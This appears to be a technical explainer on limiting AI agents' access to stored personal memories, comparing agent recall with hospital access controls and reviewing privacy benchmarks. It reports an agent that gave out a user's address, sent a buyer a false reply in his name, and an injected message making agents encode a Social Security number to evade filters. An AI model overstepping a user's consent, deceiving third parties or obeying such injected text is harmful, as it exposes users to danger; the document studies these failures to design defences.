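# Purpose-bound access to personal memory for tool-using AI agents

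## How agents recall memories and how hospitals control access to records

Purpose-bound access controls who may read personal information according to why they want to read it. Hospitals apply it to patient records. A clerk may open a chart to prepare a bill, for example, but not out of curiosity. AI agents now make such control relevant in everyday life. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through outside services such as email, booking and payment. Many agents store facts about their users and read them before acting. Hospitals have decades of experience limiting access to records, making exceptions for emergencies and checking afterwards who read what, so designers of agents might hope to borrow their method.

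### The Muse incident

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, deal with the buyers. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and answered "Yep, I'm here!" when the man arrived late at night, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press story of 19 October. According to Muse's messages, as described in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), the buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm, received the false reply at 9:27 and left at 9:38. Muse then sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account.

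Robb had supplied the address himself, as the pickup location in a broader template for replying to buyers, according to KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an updated version of the same story. Muse had offered him a choice between "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says he chose "Allow Always" and assumed that offers would still come to him for approval. Meta traced the disclosure to the "Allow Always" permission.

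David Singleton of the Muse team at first replied that in similar reports Muse turned out to have followed instructions and asked properly. Robb objected that Muse asked him nothing about this sale until the buyer had arrived. Both statements can be true, because a person can grant a broad permission once and not be asked again. Muse's explanation to Robb was that he had given a pickup location and separately approved automatic replies, and that "I incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to disclose the address. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, but it fits what Robb and Meta both say about the settings. Robb also says that he told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked friends to test it, and that five of them received the address.

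Other complaints about Muse concern different faults. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees reported receiving bank balances that were not theirs and feared that the agent was mixing up accounts. If they were right, the remedy is to keep users' data separate, and a statement of purpose would not help. Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, which is a fault in how the agent collects information. Purpose-bound access is meant for cases like Robb's, in which the agent held the right person's information, which he had knowingly provided, but used it in a way he had not foreseen.

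### From the store to the tool call

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes three things commonly called an AI system's memory: what the model learned in training, what it can access during the current interaction, and what the application saves for future use (Loomba and Leong, 2026). Talking to an assistant almost never changes the trained model. The software around the model saves notes and returns them to the model when they seem useful.

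Here, a *memory* is a piece of information about a person that an agent keeps from one session to the next, whether the user stated it or the software concluded it. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system wrongly records that the user no longer has the allergy. *Recall* is fetching memories from the store for the current task. The *context* is all the text the model has when it decides what to say or do next: the developer's instructions, the conversation, any recalled memories, and the results of earlier actions. A *tool call* is the model's request to run an outside function, with values that the model fills in.

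Suppose the same user asks the assistant to book a table for dinner. The software searches the store, finds the note about gluten, even though the request didn't mention gluten, and copies the note into the context. The model chooses a restaurant and writes a tool call to the reservation service. The call has fields for the date, the time and the number of guests, and a free-text field for remarks, where the model writes that one guest cannot eat gluten. So far, this is what the user would want. A few minutes later, the user asks the assistant to email a colleague the details of the dinner. The note is still in the context, so the model could also include it in the email's free-text field.

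A language model writes the values of a tool call a small piece of text at a time, and each piece may depend on anything in the context. In the usual design, the note about gluten carries no tag that confines it to the restaurant. A memory can also affect what the model does without being copied. For example, an assistant that has read about an illness might pick a hotel beside a clinic, and an observer could infer the illness. A developer can make disclosure less likely by adding an instruction not to mention health to colleagues, but the instruction is only more text in the context, and the model may fail to follow it.

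Software can also inspect a tool call before it is sent. Such a filter will recognise a passport number by its format, but will do worse with a paraphrase ("he'd rather not be alone overnight"). Software can withhold a memory with certainty only before it enters the context, and the check that decides whether it enters is the *recall gate*. Its placement matters because reading is hard to undo. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but that there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen.

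Memories enter the model's context in two ways. The software can insert them automatically, without the model choosing them. For example, it may load a fixed profile of the user at the start of every session, or insert the stored notes that best match the request. It finds those notes by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations that place texts of similar meaning near one another. The model can also search the store itself by writing a query to a search function, in which case the recall is a tool call.

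When a model requests memories, it can also be required to state a *declared purpose*, the use for which the requester wants to read them, and the gate can compare that purpose with the task. Automatic insertion involves no request in which to declare a purpose, so whoever designs the gate must work it out from the user's request or from the tools the task involves. The software selects memories by similarity of subject, even if the task doesn't need them. Both routes can produce *over-reading*, which means bringing more personal information into the context than the task needs, and which researchers have begun to measure.

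### How hospitals control access

A patient's record contains far more than any one member of staff needs, but a doctor who cannot open it in time may harm the patient. Hospital controls are a compromise between restricting access and providing it quickly. The rules below come from the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors.

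Hospitals control access first by role. HHS, the US health department, requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to limit access to workforce members who need it for their roles. A billing clerk's login opens billing data, and a ward nurse's login opens the charts on the ward. The nurse may open any of those charts to treat a patient, but not because the patient is her neighbour. Her role alone can't distinguish these cases, so the law also limits access by purpose of use. The standard purposes are treatment, payment and running the organisation.

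The purpose then determines how much information can be shared. The "minimum necessary" rule, reproduced in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* by the law firm Bricker Graydon, sets no fixed amount but requires an organisation to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to what is needed "to accomplish the intended purpose". For example, an insurer paying for a broken wrist can justify asking for the date and the procedure, but would struggle to justify asking for the patient's psychiatric history.

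The rule does not apply to disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or to a provider's requests for that purpose. HHS also exempts disclosures to patients of their own information and uses that patients have authorised. HHS's *FAQ 208* cites the treatment exemption in response to the concern that limits would hinder the exchange of records between clinicians. A physician often cannot tell beforehand which old entry will matter.

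The exemption for treatment covers disclosures and requests but not "uses", the law's word for what an organisation does with information internally, so a hospital's own staff remain under the role-based standard even when they are treating someone. Developers of agents may want a similar exemption, arguing that an assistant cannot know in advance which memory will prove helpful. Their argument is much weaker, because forgetting a room preference leads to a bad night's sleep, and because the exemption for treatment assumes that a trained professional will receive the information.

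An *emergency override* grants access against the normal rule because waiting could cause serious harm, and logs that access for later review. Federal rules require organisations to establish procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency (GPO, 2020). Hospitals usually do this through a mechanism for opening electronic health records (EHRs) called "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. According to the American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, users must authenticate again and document a specific reason before opening a chart marked for heightened security, and security or compliance staff monitor each access.

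The mechanism stops anyone outside the patient's care team, and the reason they enter may be routine rather than an emergency. Some hospitals apply it to the records of all their own employees. HIPAA does not specifically require this, and the AMA advises hospitals to reserve it for employees who ask, because the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients. The same screen therefore allows access in emergencies and slows down routine work, which helps explain why hospital logs contain so many overrides that were not emergencies.

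The last control is the *audit log*, which records who read what, when, and for what declared purpose. According to d3rx's compliance summary, *HIPAA Technical Safeguards (45 CFR 164.312)*, systems holding health information must have mechanisms that record and examine activity in them. Each user must also have a unique name or number, without which the log could not show who read a record.

Hospitals usually don't ask staff why they are opening a record. They assume a purpose from the person's role and membership of the care team, allow access, and rely on logs and the prospect of discipline to deter staff who have no good reason to look. Staff have to state a purpose mainly when they "break the glass", which means overriding the normal access restrictions.

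### Settings and purposes

*Contextual integrity*, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, gives a more exact account of what a purpose is supposed to protect. It holds that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor who tells a neurologist about a patient's epilepsy follows the norms of medicine, but would break them by telling the patient's employer.

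Under the theory, the problem in the Muse incident was the terms on which the address was released. The recipient and the kind of information were ordinary, since Marketplace sellers do give buyers their address and Robb had entered his for that use. But a seller expects to release the address after accepting an offer, knowing that somebody is coming. A label on the memory that read "for arranging pickups" would have let the address through. To stop it, the label would have had to read something like "for buyers whose offer Robb has accepted", and the gate would have needed a way to check that he had.

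*Purpose limitation* is a principle of European and British data protection law. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process them in a way incompatible with those purposes. When Meta launched Muse in Britain, Paul Arnold, chief executive of the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, wrote in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that any organisation developing or deploying AI agents is responsible for complying with data protection law. The ICO had told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, and Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting.

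Purpose limitation and contextual integrity can give different answers about whether a recall is acceptable. Under purpose limitation, the organisation states the purpose, and a company may be tempted to choose one as broad as "personalising your assistant", which would cover nearly any recall. Regulators can object that such a purpose is not specific. Contextual integrity relies on what people in the setting expect, which is closer to what users care about but harder to write into software. An agent's memory needs something in between. Each memory should carry a label giving its *permitted purpose*, a use for which it may be read. Designers can take hospital access controls as a working model, but HIPAA will seldom require them to build such labels, because a consumer assistant that stores a note about its user's epilepsy is ordinarily not run by a health provider or a provider's contractor.

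### A hotel booking

We can test each step of that model with one invented task. A user asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference and email the confirmation to the user's manager. The assistant has five stored memories.

| Memory | Use in booking the hotel | Use in the email to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Room preferences | Yes | None |
| Passport number | Only if the hotel asks for it | None |
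| Epilepsy and its medication | Perhaps indirectly | None |
| Dispute with the employer | None | None, and harmful if disclosed |
| Sister's address | None | None |

The task is deliberately ordinary. It needs two tool calls, which go to recipients with very different claims on the user's information. The hotel may have a legal duty to record a passport number, while the manager has no use for it. The medical memory is harder to handle. Someone with epilepsy may be safer with a shower than a bath, so the condition is relevant to the choice of room, but the assistant can ask for a shower without giving a reason. If the user had a seizure during the trip, the name of the medication might be the most useful information in the store, so access rules should not withhold it from a paramedic.

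The task requires neither the dispute nor the sister's address, but a similarity search could return both because the dispute, like the conference, concerns work, and the address is a place to stay. The sister also never agreed to the agent having her address. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips that an agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, whether or not they consented.

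If all five memories enter the context when the assistant looks for a hotel, all five are still there when it writes to the manager. A careful human assistant who knew about the dispute wouldn't mention it. A model probably won't either, most of the time, but the user then depends on it to leave such details out of every message it sends.

US health law already provides for software that reads records. The access rule in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* admits only "persons or software programs" with granted rights. But hospital access controls were developed for clinicians, who can lose their licence and usually know why they are opening a chart. A model's declared purpose is generated text that a hostile web page in the same context can influence, and the threat of a disciplinary hearing does not deter the model. In other respects software is easier to control, because a gate can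 examine every recall and a demand for reasons does not keep a patient waiting. These differences raise the question of which hospital controls still work when the reader is software.

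## What agents read when nothing limits recall

A recall gate takes work to build and will sometimes withhold a memory the agent could have used well. Whether it is worth having depends on how agents behave without one. If a model with free access to personal information reads only what the task requires and shares only what the recipient should have, the gate adds little but delay. Researchers have tested for both behaviors since late 2025, mostly using generated records of fictional people.

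### Reading more than the task needs

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent's tools return to it, whereas most earlier tests looked at what the agent said or sent. Its 1,182 cases cover 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and education. In each case, the agent receives an ordinary request with no attempt to trick it, a set of synthetic records, and eight tools for searching databases, opening files and sending messages.

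Before running any model, the researchers fixed a minimum scope for each case: the sources, fields, dates and file formats that the task requires. They excluded an item if the agent could complete the task correctly without it, even if the item would have been useful as confirmation or background. They also checked that there was at least one way to complete the task within the scope.

In one case, the agent must retrieve a patient's fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. It can request those two fields by name or request every field with an asterisk, which also returns the patient's national identity number and home address. The agent can look up the list of fields first, so any over-reading here results from its own request. The cases cover seven kinds of over-reading.

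| What the agent reads beyond the task | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated file with an ordinary name | 217 | A staff roster in the same folder as a patient's results |
| An unrelated file whose name advertises sensitive contents | 158 | A file of passwords and keys |
| The requested document in another format | 145 | The spreadsheet behind a loan report, which reveals an offshore fund |
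| Records from outside the period in question | 138 | A full history of vital signs instead of today's |
| Extra fields in the right record | 218 | An identity number and address alongside glucose |
| A source marked confidential | 163 | A judge's notes on a case |
| Details that support a sensitive inference | 143 | Purchases of prenatal vitamins, when the task needs a loyalty balance |

A case counts as over-reading if any tool returned even one out-of-scope item. All ten agents over-read, in 6.8% to 52% of cases. The researchers reran five of them with an added privacy instruction.

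| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with over-reading | With a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
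| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | Not tested |

Models that completed more tasks tended to over-read more, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This is partly because an agent that gives up early reads little; for every model, the rate of over-reading is slightly higher among completed tasks. But a model doesn't seem to need to over-read to perform well. GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-read in fewer than half as many cases. Since the ten models come from four families, the correlation may also partly reflect how each company trains its models.

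Most of the over-reading did not show in the agents' answers. Claude Sonnet 4's answers disclosed the sensitive fact in only about a third of the cases where it had over-read, so checking answers alone would have missed the rest. But when the researchers switched off the tools and asked a follow-up question aimed at the sensitive fact, the models disclosed it in 17% to 58% of all cases. That rate includes cases (13% on average) where the researchers had detected no over-reading, so it isn't a measure of reading.

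The privacy instruction described the model as a privacy-aware assistant, listed protected categories such as health and financial records, and prohibited exposing them without authorisation. It lowered over-reading by 3.7 to 12.7 percentage points, but every model's rate stayed above half its original level. The instruction is more about exposing data than fetching it, so one about which records to open might work better. Warnings in the records themselves had no reliable effect. In 44 cases the sensitive text carried a notice such as "CONFIDENTIAL", and seven of the ten models disclosed more in those cases than in the others when asked the follow-up question, five of them by at least three percentage points. The notices may not have caused the increase, because the sample is small and these cases differ from the rest in other ways.

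PrivacyPeek's agents chose what to open in files and databases. The closest equivalent for memory is a model that writes queries to search its own store. When software inserts memories automatically, the model doesn't choose what to read, so what matters is how it uses the memories it is given.

### Passing memories on

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case, in which the whole store enters the context. They generated ten fictional users with about 147 stored facts each, covering health, money, work, relationships and legal trouble. They put all of a user's facts before each request, in the format OpenAI's assistant uses. The model had to write a message to a particular recipient for a stated purpose, such as applying to a bank for a loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord.

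Each model received two scores. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that its messages include. The violation rate is the share of a user's facts that the model reveals at least once when it should withhold them, across five attempts at every task. Because a single disclosure counts as a violation, the rate grows with use. If each message reveals a fact with probability *p*, and messages are independent, then the probability that *n* messages reveal it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if *p* is 0.001, the probability over 200 messages is about 18%.

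OpenAI's GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after forty. When the researchers ran each of the forty prompts five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. A developer who tries each task once and sees no leak has therefore learned little about whether the next message will leak.

Among the eight models in the main comparison, GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, at 14.8%, but included only 44.0% of the necessary facts. Qwen3 32B included 57.6% and had a violation rate of 69.1%. GPT-4o had fewer violations partly because it shared less information overall. Stricter privacy instructions similarly lowered both violations and completeness for GPT-5. However, fewer violations don't always mean much lower completeness. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5 was nearly as complete as Qwen3 32B, with about a third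 of the violations.

Many errors involved facts on the relevant subject. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. In other cases, agents leaked facts on unrelated subjects, telling a financial aid office about a higher dose of blood pressure medication, a landlord about a suspended nursing licence, and an emergency room about a withheld bonus.

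The most relevant result for a recall gate comes from an experiment on five of the users. The researchers kept the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added facts that the task did not call for. Violations rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same. A gate that kept out exactly those extra facts would therefore have reduced leaks without making the messages less complete. The researchers could identify the extra facts because they had already labelled every fact for every task, but a gate in a real assistant would need another way to identify them.

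### Newer models and working products

The newest models tested in PrivacyPeek, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and the newest in CIMemories is GPT-5. Later work mostly measures what agents disclose, so it is less clear how much 2026 models read beyond what they need.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers opened free accounts for two invented people and worked 83 kinds of personal detail into ordinary conversations, without asking the products to remember anything. ChatGPT kept 67 of the 83 and Claude kept 26. The researchers then tested whether stored details would reach the recipient of an email, but only with Gemini, because the other products did not send email on their own in the study.

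Gemini's emails disclosed the tested detail 31.9% of the time, although nobody had mentioned it in the current conversation. Of the 83 details, 59 reached a recipient at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport and phone numbers were mostly protected. In this test, Gemini had stored the details from pasted text containing cues such as "remember", and the prompts that led to the emails were adversarial or contained unintended triggers. The test therefore shows that a current product can leak personal details in this way, but not how often it does so in normal use.

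Simulations of office work and shared systems also find frequent leaks, with wide differences between models. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues report violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% for frontier models that retrieve company information. *PiSAs* (2026) tested systems that serve several users, using models that included GPT-5.6-Sol. OpenAI's models had the lowest overall violation rates, and the Kimi models consistently had the highest.

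A model that scores well may score worse after fine-tuning, the further training companies often give a model on examples of the work they want it to do. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 office requests with two equally effective answers to each. In one version the assistant used whatever emails and files it judged relevant, and in the other it asked the user before opening them. Neither version contained a privacy violation. The researchers fine-tuned copies of six models, mostly OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, on one version or the other.

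On PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios about whether an agent should share something, the copies that had learned to take information without asking lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy. On CIMemories they lost about 15%. The copies that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%. Real training data had milder effects. Training on conversations about emotional situations reduced two models' accuracy on PrivacyLens by 20% to 24%, customer service exchanges reduced it by 17% to 19%, and school mathematics problems made almost no difference. Scores on a standard test of whether agents refuse harmful tasks changed by at most 2%, so a company that ran only that test would have missed the privacy failures. A gate outside the model keeps the same rules after retraining, which is a reason not to rely on the model's discretion alone.

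### Traces of memories that the output never mentions

CIMemories counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it explicitly and in full. An output filter is similarly limited to what it recognises in the text. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a memory can be detected when the text does not mention it. The wording, length and layout of a model's output depend on everything in its context, so a memory might change them slightly.

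In their experiment on memories, the researchers took 15 facts about one CIMemories user, placed random selections of them in the context of Claude Opus 4.6, and had it write messages for the CIMemories tasks. They then trained a small language model on such messages to judge whether each fact had been in the context. For comparison, a second language model simply read the messages and looked for each fact.

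The score is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The trained detector scored 0.319 and the reader 0.058. If each fact were present half the time, the detector would be right about 66% of the time and the reader about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. With both limited to the reader's false positive rate of 2.4%, the detector found 14.0% of the facts that were present and the reader 8.2%.

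In one example, the model wrote an email to a performance review committee about changes in the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, which both methods detected. The context also showed that the user had read two books about adoption. The email did not mention adoption or books, but the detector correctly classified this fact as present in the context.

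The effect is modest, and the evidence comes from one user and one model. The detector infers that a given memory was present but does not reconstruct unknown ones, and training it requires access to the same model and a list of candidate memories. A company that corresponds with many people's assistants might be able to train one, but a manager who receives one email about a hotel could not.

The same study found much stronger effects for secret numbers. The researchers told models to protect a number and then gave them unrelated requests, such as listing random numbers. Trained detectors used the replies alone to recover every two-digit secret held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of Opus's four-digit secrets. The models seem to avoid the protected number, so its absence is noticeable. For several models, including Opus, a more forceful instruction to keep the number secret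 made it easier to recover.

Deliberate attacks are harder for output filters to catch. Fairoze and colleagues also sent personal agents a message that induced them to encode each digit of the user's Social Security number as a number of exclamation marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked the whole number in 29 of 70 trials without writing out the digits, so a filter looking for nine digits would have missed it. Filters remain useful against plain disclosure, which is the more common danger, but an agent cannot reveal a memory even in encoded form if that memory never entered its context.

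### Disputes over what a task needs

All these rates depend on somebody's judgement of what was necessary. PrivacyPeek's test of removing an item is clear but strict. It counts opening the spreadsheet behind a loan report as over-reading, even though the agent may be checking the report's figures, as a careful employee would. The test also excludes the epilepsy memory in the hotel example, because the assistant can book a room without it, but the user might prefer an assistant that read it and asked for a room with a shower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a workplace the owner of a process should set its scope together with a privacy reviewer or a domain expert, but the user of a personal assistant has no such colleagues to help.

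CIMemories leaves out the most disputed cases. GPT-5 labelled each fact for each task while playing three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it, and the researchers kept a label only if all three agreed every time. On average, each task had about 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold and 56 with no agreed label. The reported violations are therefore fairly clear, at least in the opinion of one language model, but a gate would have to decide about the other 56 too. Judging facts one at a time also misses secrets that emerge only when someone combines memories from separate sessions, the subject of *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026).

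PrivacyPeek's invented cases all contain something tempting to over-read, which most real errands may not, so the rates may overstate how often agents over-read in daily use. But the benchmark assumes honest users, sound tools and no hostile instructions hidden in the records, and attackers would raise the rates.

### Keeping memories out by similarity

The simplest gate admits only memories that resemble the request. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this gate in *PersistBench*, as part of a wider study of 18 models in ordinary chat, without tools. Each of the 500 samples pairs a question with a short list of memories. In 200 samples, memories from one part of the user's life can intrude on an answer about another. In another 200, the user's stored beliefs can lead the model to agree with the user when the question calls for an objective answer. The last 100 test whether the model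 uses a memory it should use.

The median failure rate was 53% for intrusion and 97.8% for undue agreement. These figures exaggerate the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for samples that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. The models also differed greatly. Memories intruded in 4% of GPT-5.2's samples, but it failed to use helpful memories properly in 23%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding rates were 18% and 2%. Undue agreement is another way a memory can affect the output without appearing in it, though it does not breach privacy, since only the user sees the answer.

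The researchers then kept only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. Raising the required similarity from 0 to 60% cut average intrusion from 50% to 0 and undue agreement from 88% to 14%, but it did so by excluding nearly every memory, and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When another language model chose the memories instead, intrusion fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%, but undue agreement hardly changed. *HEAMS* (2026) evaluates agent memory systems more broadly.

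Similarity is a poor test of whether an agent should read a memory. It measures what the memory is about, and neither the memory's text nor its embedding records which uses the user would accept. A search for a conference hotel could therefore return the memory of the dispute with the employer.

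## Labelling memories with the purposes they may serve

A label stored with a memory can record which uses the user accepts. Database researchers worked out how to write such labels more than twenty years ago, for companies that held customer data.

### From customer records to a tree of purposes

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that databases take on the duty of confidentiality in the Hippocratic Oath. The first of the paper's ten principles is that a database must store each piece of personal information with the purposes for which the company collected it. Another is that the database may run only queries consistent with those purposes.

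Their example is an online bookseller with two customers. Alice lets the shop use her details only for her purchase, while Bob also agrees to registration and recommendations. Each record has an extra field listing the purposes its owner accepted, and each query is tagged with a purpose. A query tagged "recommendations" therefore returns Bob's books but not Alice's. Purposes also determine how long the shop keeps the data. It keeps Alice's order for one month and Bob's for ten years, because recommendations have a longer retention period. An agent could likewise delete a passport number after the trip it was needed for.

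A single label for a whole record is too coarse for some customers. Suppose Bob accepts telemarketing calls on his home number but not on his business number. If the database records consent per person, a telemarketing query returns both numbers. Agrawal and colleagues suggest either splitting the purpose in two or labelling each field separately.

Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, turned the idea into an exact rule. They arrange purposes in a tree that runs from general to specific. Marketing, for instance, divides into direct and third-party marketing, and direct marketing divides into email, phone and post. Each label has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. To check a request, the software first extends both lists:

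- Allowed purposes extend downwards. Allowing direct marketing also allows email, phone and post.
- Prohibited purposes extend downwards and upwards. Prohibiting direct email also prohibits the kinds of email below it, and direct marketing, marketing and "general purpose" above it.

A request complies if and only if its declared purpose *d* is in the extended allowed list *A*\* and not in the extended prohibited list *P*\* (*d* ∈ *A*\* and *d* ∉ *P*\*).

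Suppose a customer allows administration and direct marketing but prohibits direct email. Requests for phone or postal marketing comply, but requests for email marketing do not. A request for "direct marketing" also fails, even though the customer allowed it by name, because it could include email. This prevents a company from evading a prohibition by declaring a vaguer purpose. But the rule gives no protection if the label allows "general purpose" and prohibits nothing, because every request complies.

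The prohibited list isn't strictly necessary, because one could subtract it from the allowed list and store the result. Byun and colleagues keep it because many policies are naturally bans, such as a company's decision not to use data about children under 13 for marketing. They also keep it because a ban guarantees that nobody obtains the data for that purpose, whatever else the label allows. Checking both lists takes little computation, just two bitwise operations if each purpose is one bit in a string.

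### Purpose codes in health records

Health-record standards already have lists of purposes. HL7, which develops many of the formats hospitals use to exchange data, publishes two. *GeneralPurposeOfUse* (2014) has nine codes: treatment, emergency treatment, payment, insurance coverage, operations, research, public health, marketing and patient requests. *PurposeOfUse* (2024) expands these into 63 codes on four levels and includes newer uses such as training machine-learning models.

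In the longer list, "break the glass" is a kind of emergency treatment, which is a kind of treatment. If a hospital applied the rule above to this hierarchy, allowing a record to be used for treatment would also allow its use for breaking the glass. But prohibiting treatment would also prohibit breaking the glass, so an override meant to bypass a prohibition has to work outside the rule.

TEFCA is a US framework through which health organisations exchange records. The Sequoia Project's *SOP* (2026), part of TEFCA's rules, permits exchange only for authorised purposes. According to *TEFCA Updates* (2026), each transaction must include a code for its purpose, and the codes have two levels, with care coordination, for example, under health care operations. TEFCA also distinguishes purposes for which an organisation must release records from those for which it may. Under an earlier version of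 the rules, The Sequoia Project's *SOP Exchange Purposes* (2025), organisations had to answer one defined class of treatment requests and patients' requests for their own records, but could decline requests made for payment or operations purposes. Similarly, a permitted purpose on a memory should allow the gate to admit the memory without obliging it to.

Purposes do not always fit a tree. HL7's *CDex Purpose of Use Value Set* places care planning under both treatment and operations. If the rule were applied to this structure, a patient who allowed only treatment would also have allowed care planning for administrative reasons. Byun and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using separate entries for direct email and third-party email.

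These lists describe the work of health institutions, and none has a code for a task such as booking a hotel. The international standard, ISO's *Health informatics — Classification of purposes for processing personal health information* (2024), defines only high-level categories and leaves the specific purposes to each health organisation or authority. The developer of a personal assistant would need to write a new tree of purposes, but could borrow the method of starting with a few general ones and dividing them where necessary.

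### Labels for the hotel booking

A small tree is enough for the hotel example:

- Any purpose
  - Travel
    - Choosing a room
    - Registering as a guest
  - Correspondence
    - Work email
    - Family messages
  - Medical care
  - Legal advice

The assistant makes two requests for memories, one to choose a room and one to write to the manager. The rule gives these results with the labels below, which a cautious user might accept.

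| Memory | Allowed | Prohibited | Request for "choosing a room" | Request for "work email" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room preferences | Travel | None | Admitted | Withheld |
| Passport number | Registering as a guest | None | Withheld | Withheld |
| Epilepsy and its medication | Medical care | Work email | Withheld | Withheld |
| Dispute with the employer | Legal advice | Work email | Withheld | Withheld |
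| Sister's address | Family messages | None | Withheld | Withheld |

The email is still complete, because its contents come from the hotel's confirmation and not from memory. If the hotel asks for a passport number, the assistant makes a third request, for "registering as a guest", and receives the number. A request for "travel" in general would return the room preferences but not the passport number, because permission to use a memory for a specific purpose does not cover the broader purposes that include it.

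The epilepsy memory is harder to label. Without it, the assistant may book a room with a bath. But allowing it for "choosing a room" would put the diagnosis and the medication into the context before the model writes to the manager. It would be better to store a second memory, "book a room with a shower", and label it for travel. The original memory's "medical care" label would already permit a paramedic's request, without an override.

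The two prohibitions make no difference in the table, since neither memory is allowed in work email anyway. They matter if the user later widens a label, for example by allowing the dispute to be mentioned in all correspondence so that the assistant can write to a union. Without the prohibition, the assistant could then mention the dispute in its next email to the manager.

### Who writes the label, and what happens without one

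Users know best which uses of a memory they would accept, but they may not know that the memory exists. The FORGETMENOT audit found that assistants store many details without being asked. Few users would label hundreds of these memories by hand.

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model assign each memory to one of eleven categories, such as health, finance or housing, and then listed the memories under those headings. In tests of seven models on PersistBench, the headings reduced how often memories from one part of life intruded on another by an average of 5.7 percentage points compared with a plain list. When the classifier could add its own categories, the rate fell by 8.8 points, from 56.2%, and failures to use a helpful memory fell from 23.3% to 20.7%.

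The gain is modest partly because every memory still reached the model, so the headings were only a hint. The method could also fail when a memory belonged to several categories or the classifier chose the wrong one. If a gate used these categories to control access, such a mistake would wrongly hide or release a memory. The headings also sort memories by subject, a weakness they share with similarity search. The epilepsy memory is about health, but the user may want it to influence a hotel booking.

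A third option is a fixed rule based on where the information came from. This matters for security because a label is a kind of permission, which a hostile web page should not be able to write. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases the level of a stored statement partly on its source. The levels run from descriptions, which only report what somebody said, through attributes, preferences and rules to permissions. The user's own words can establish any of these, but a web page or an incoming email can establish only a description. If a page states that the user has approved sharing a passport number, the agent can report the statement but can't treat it as approval.

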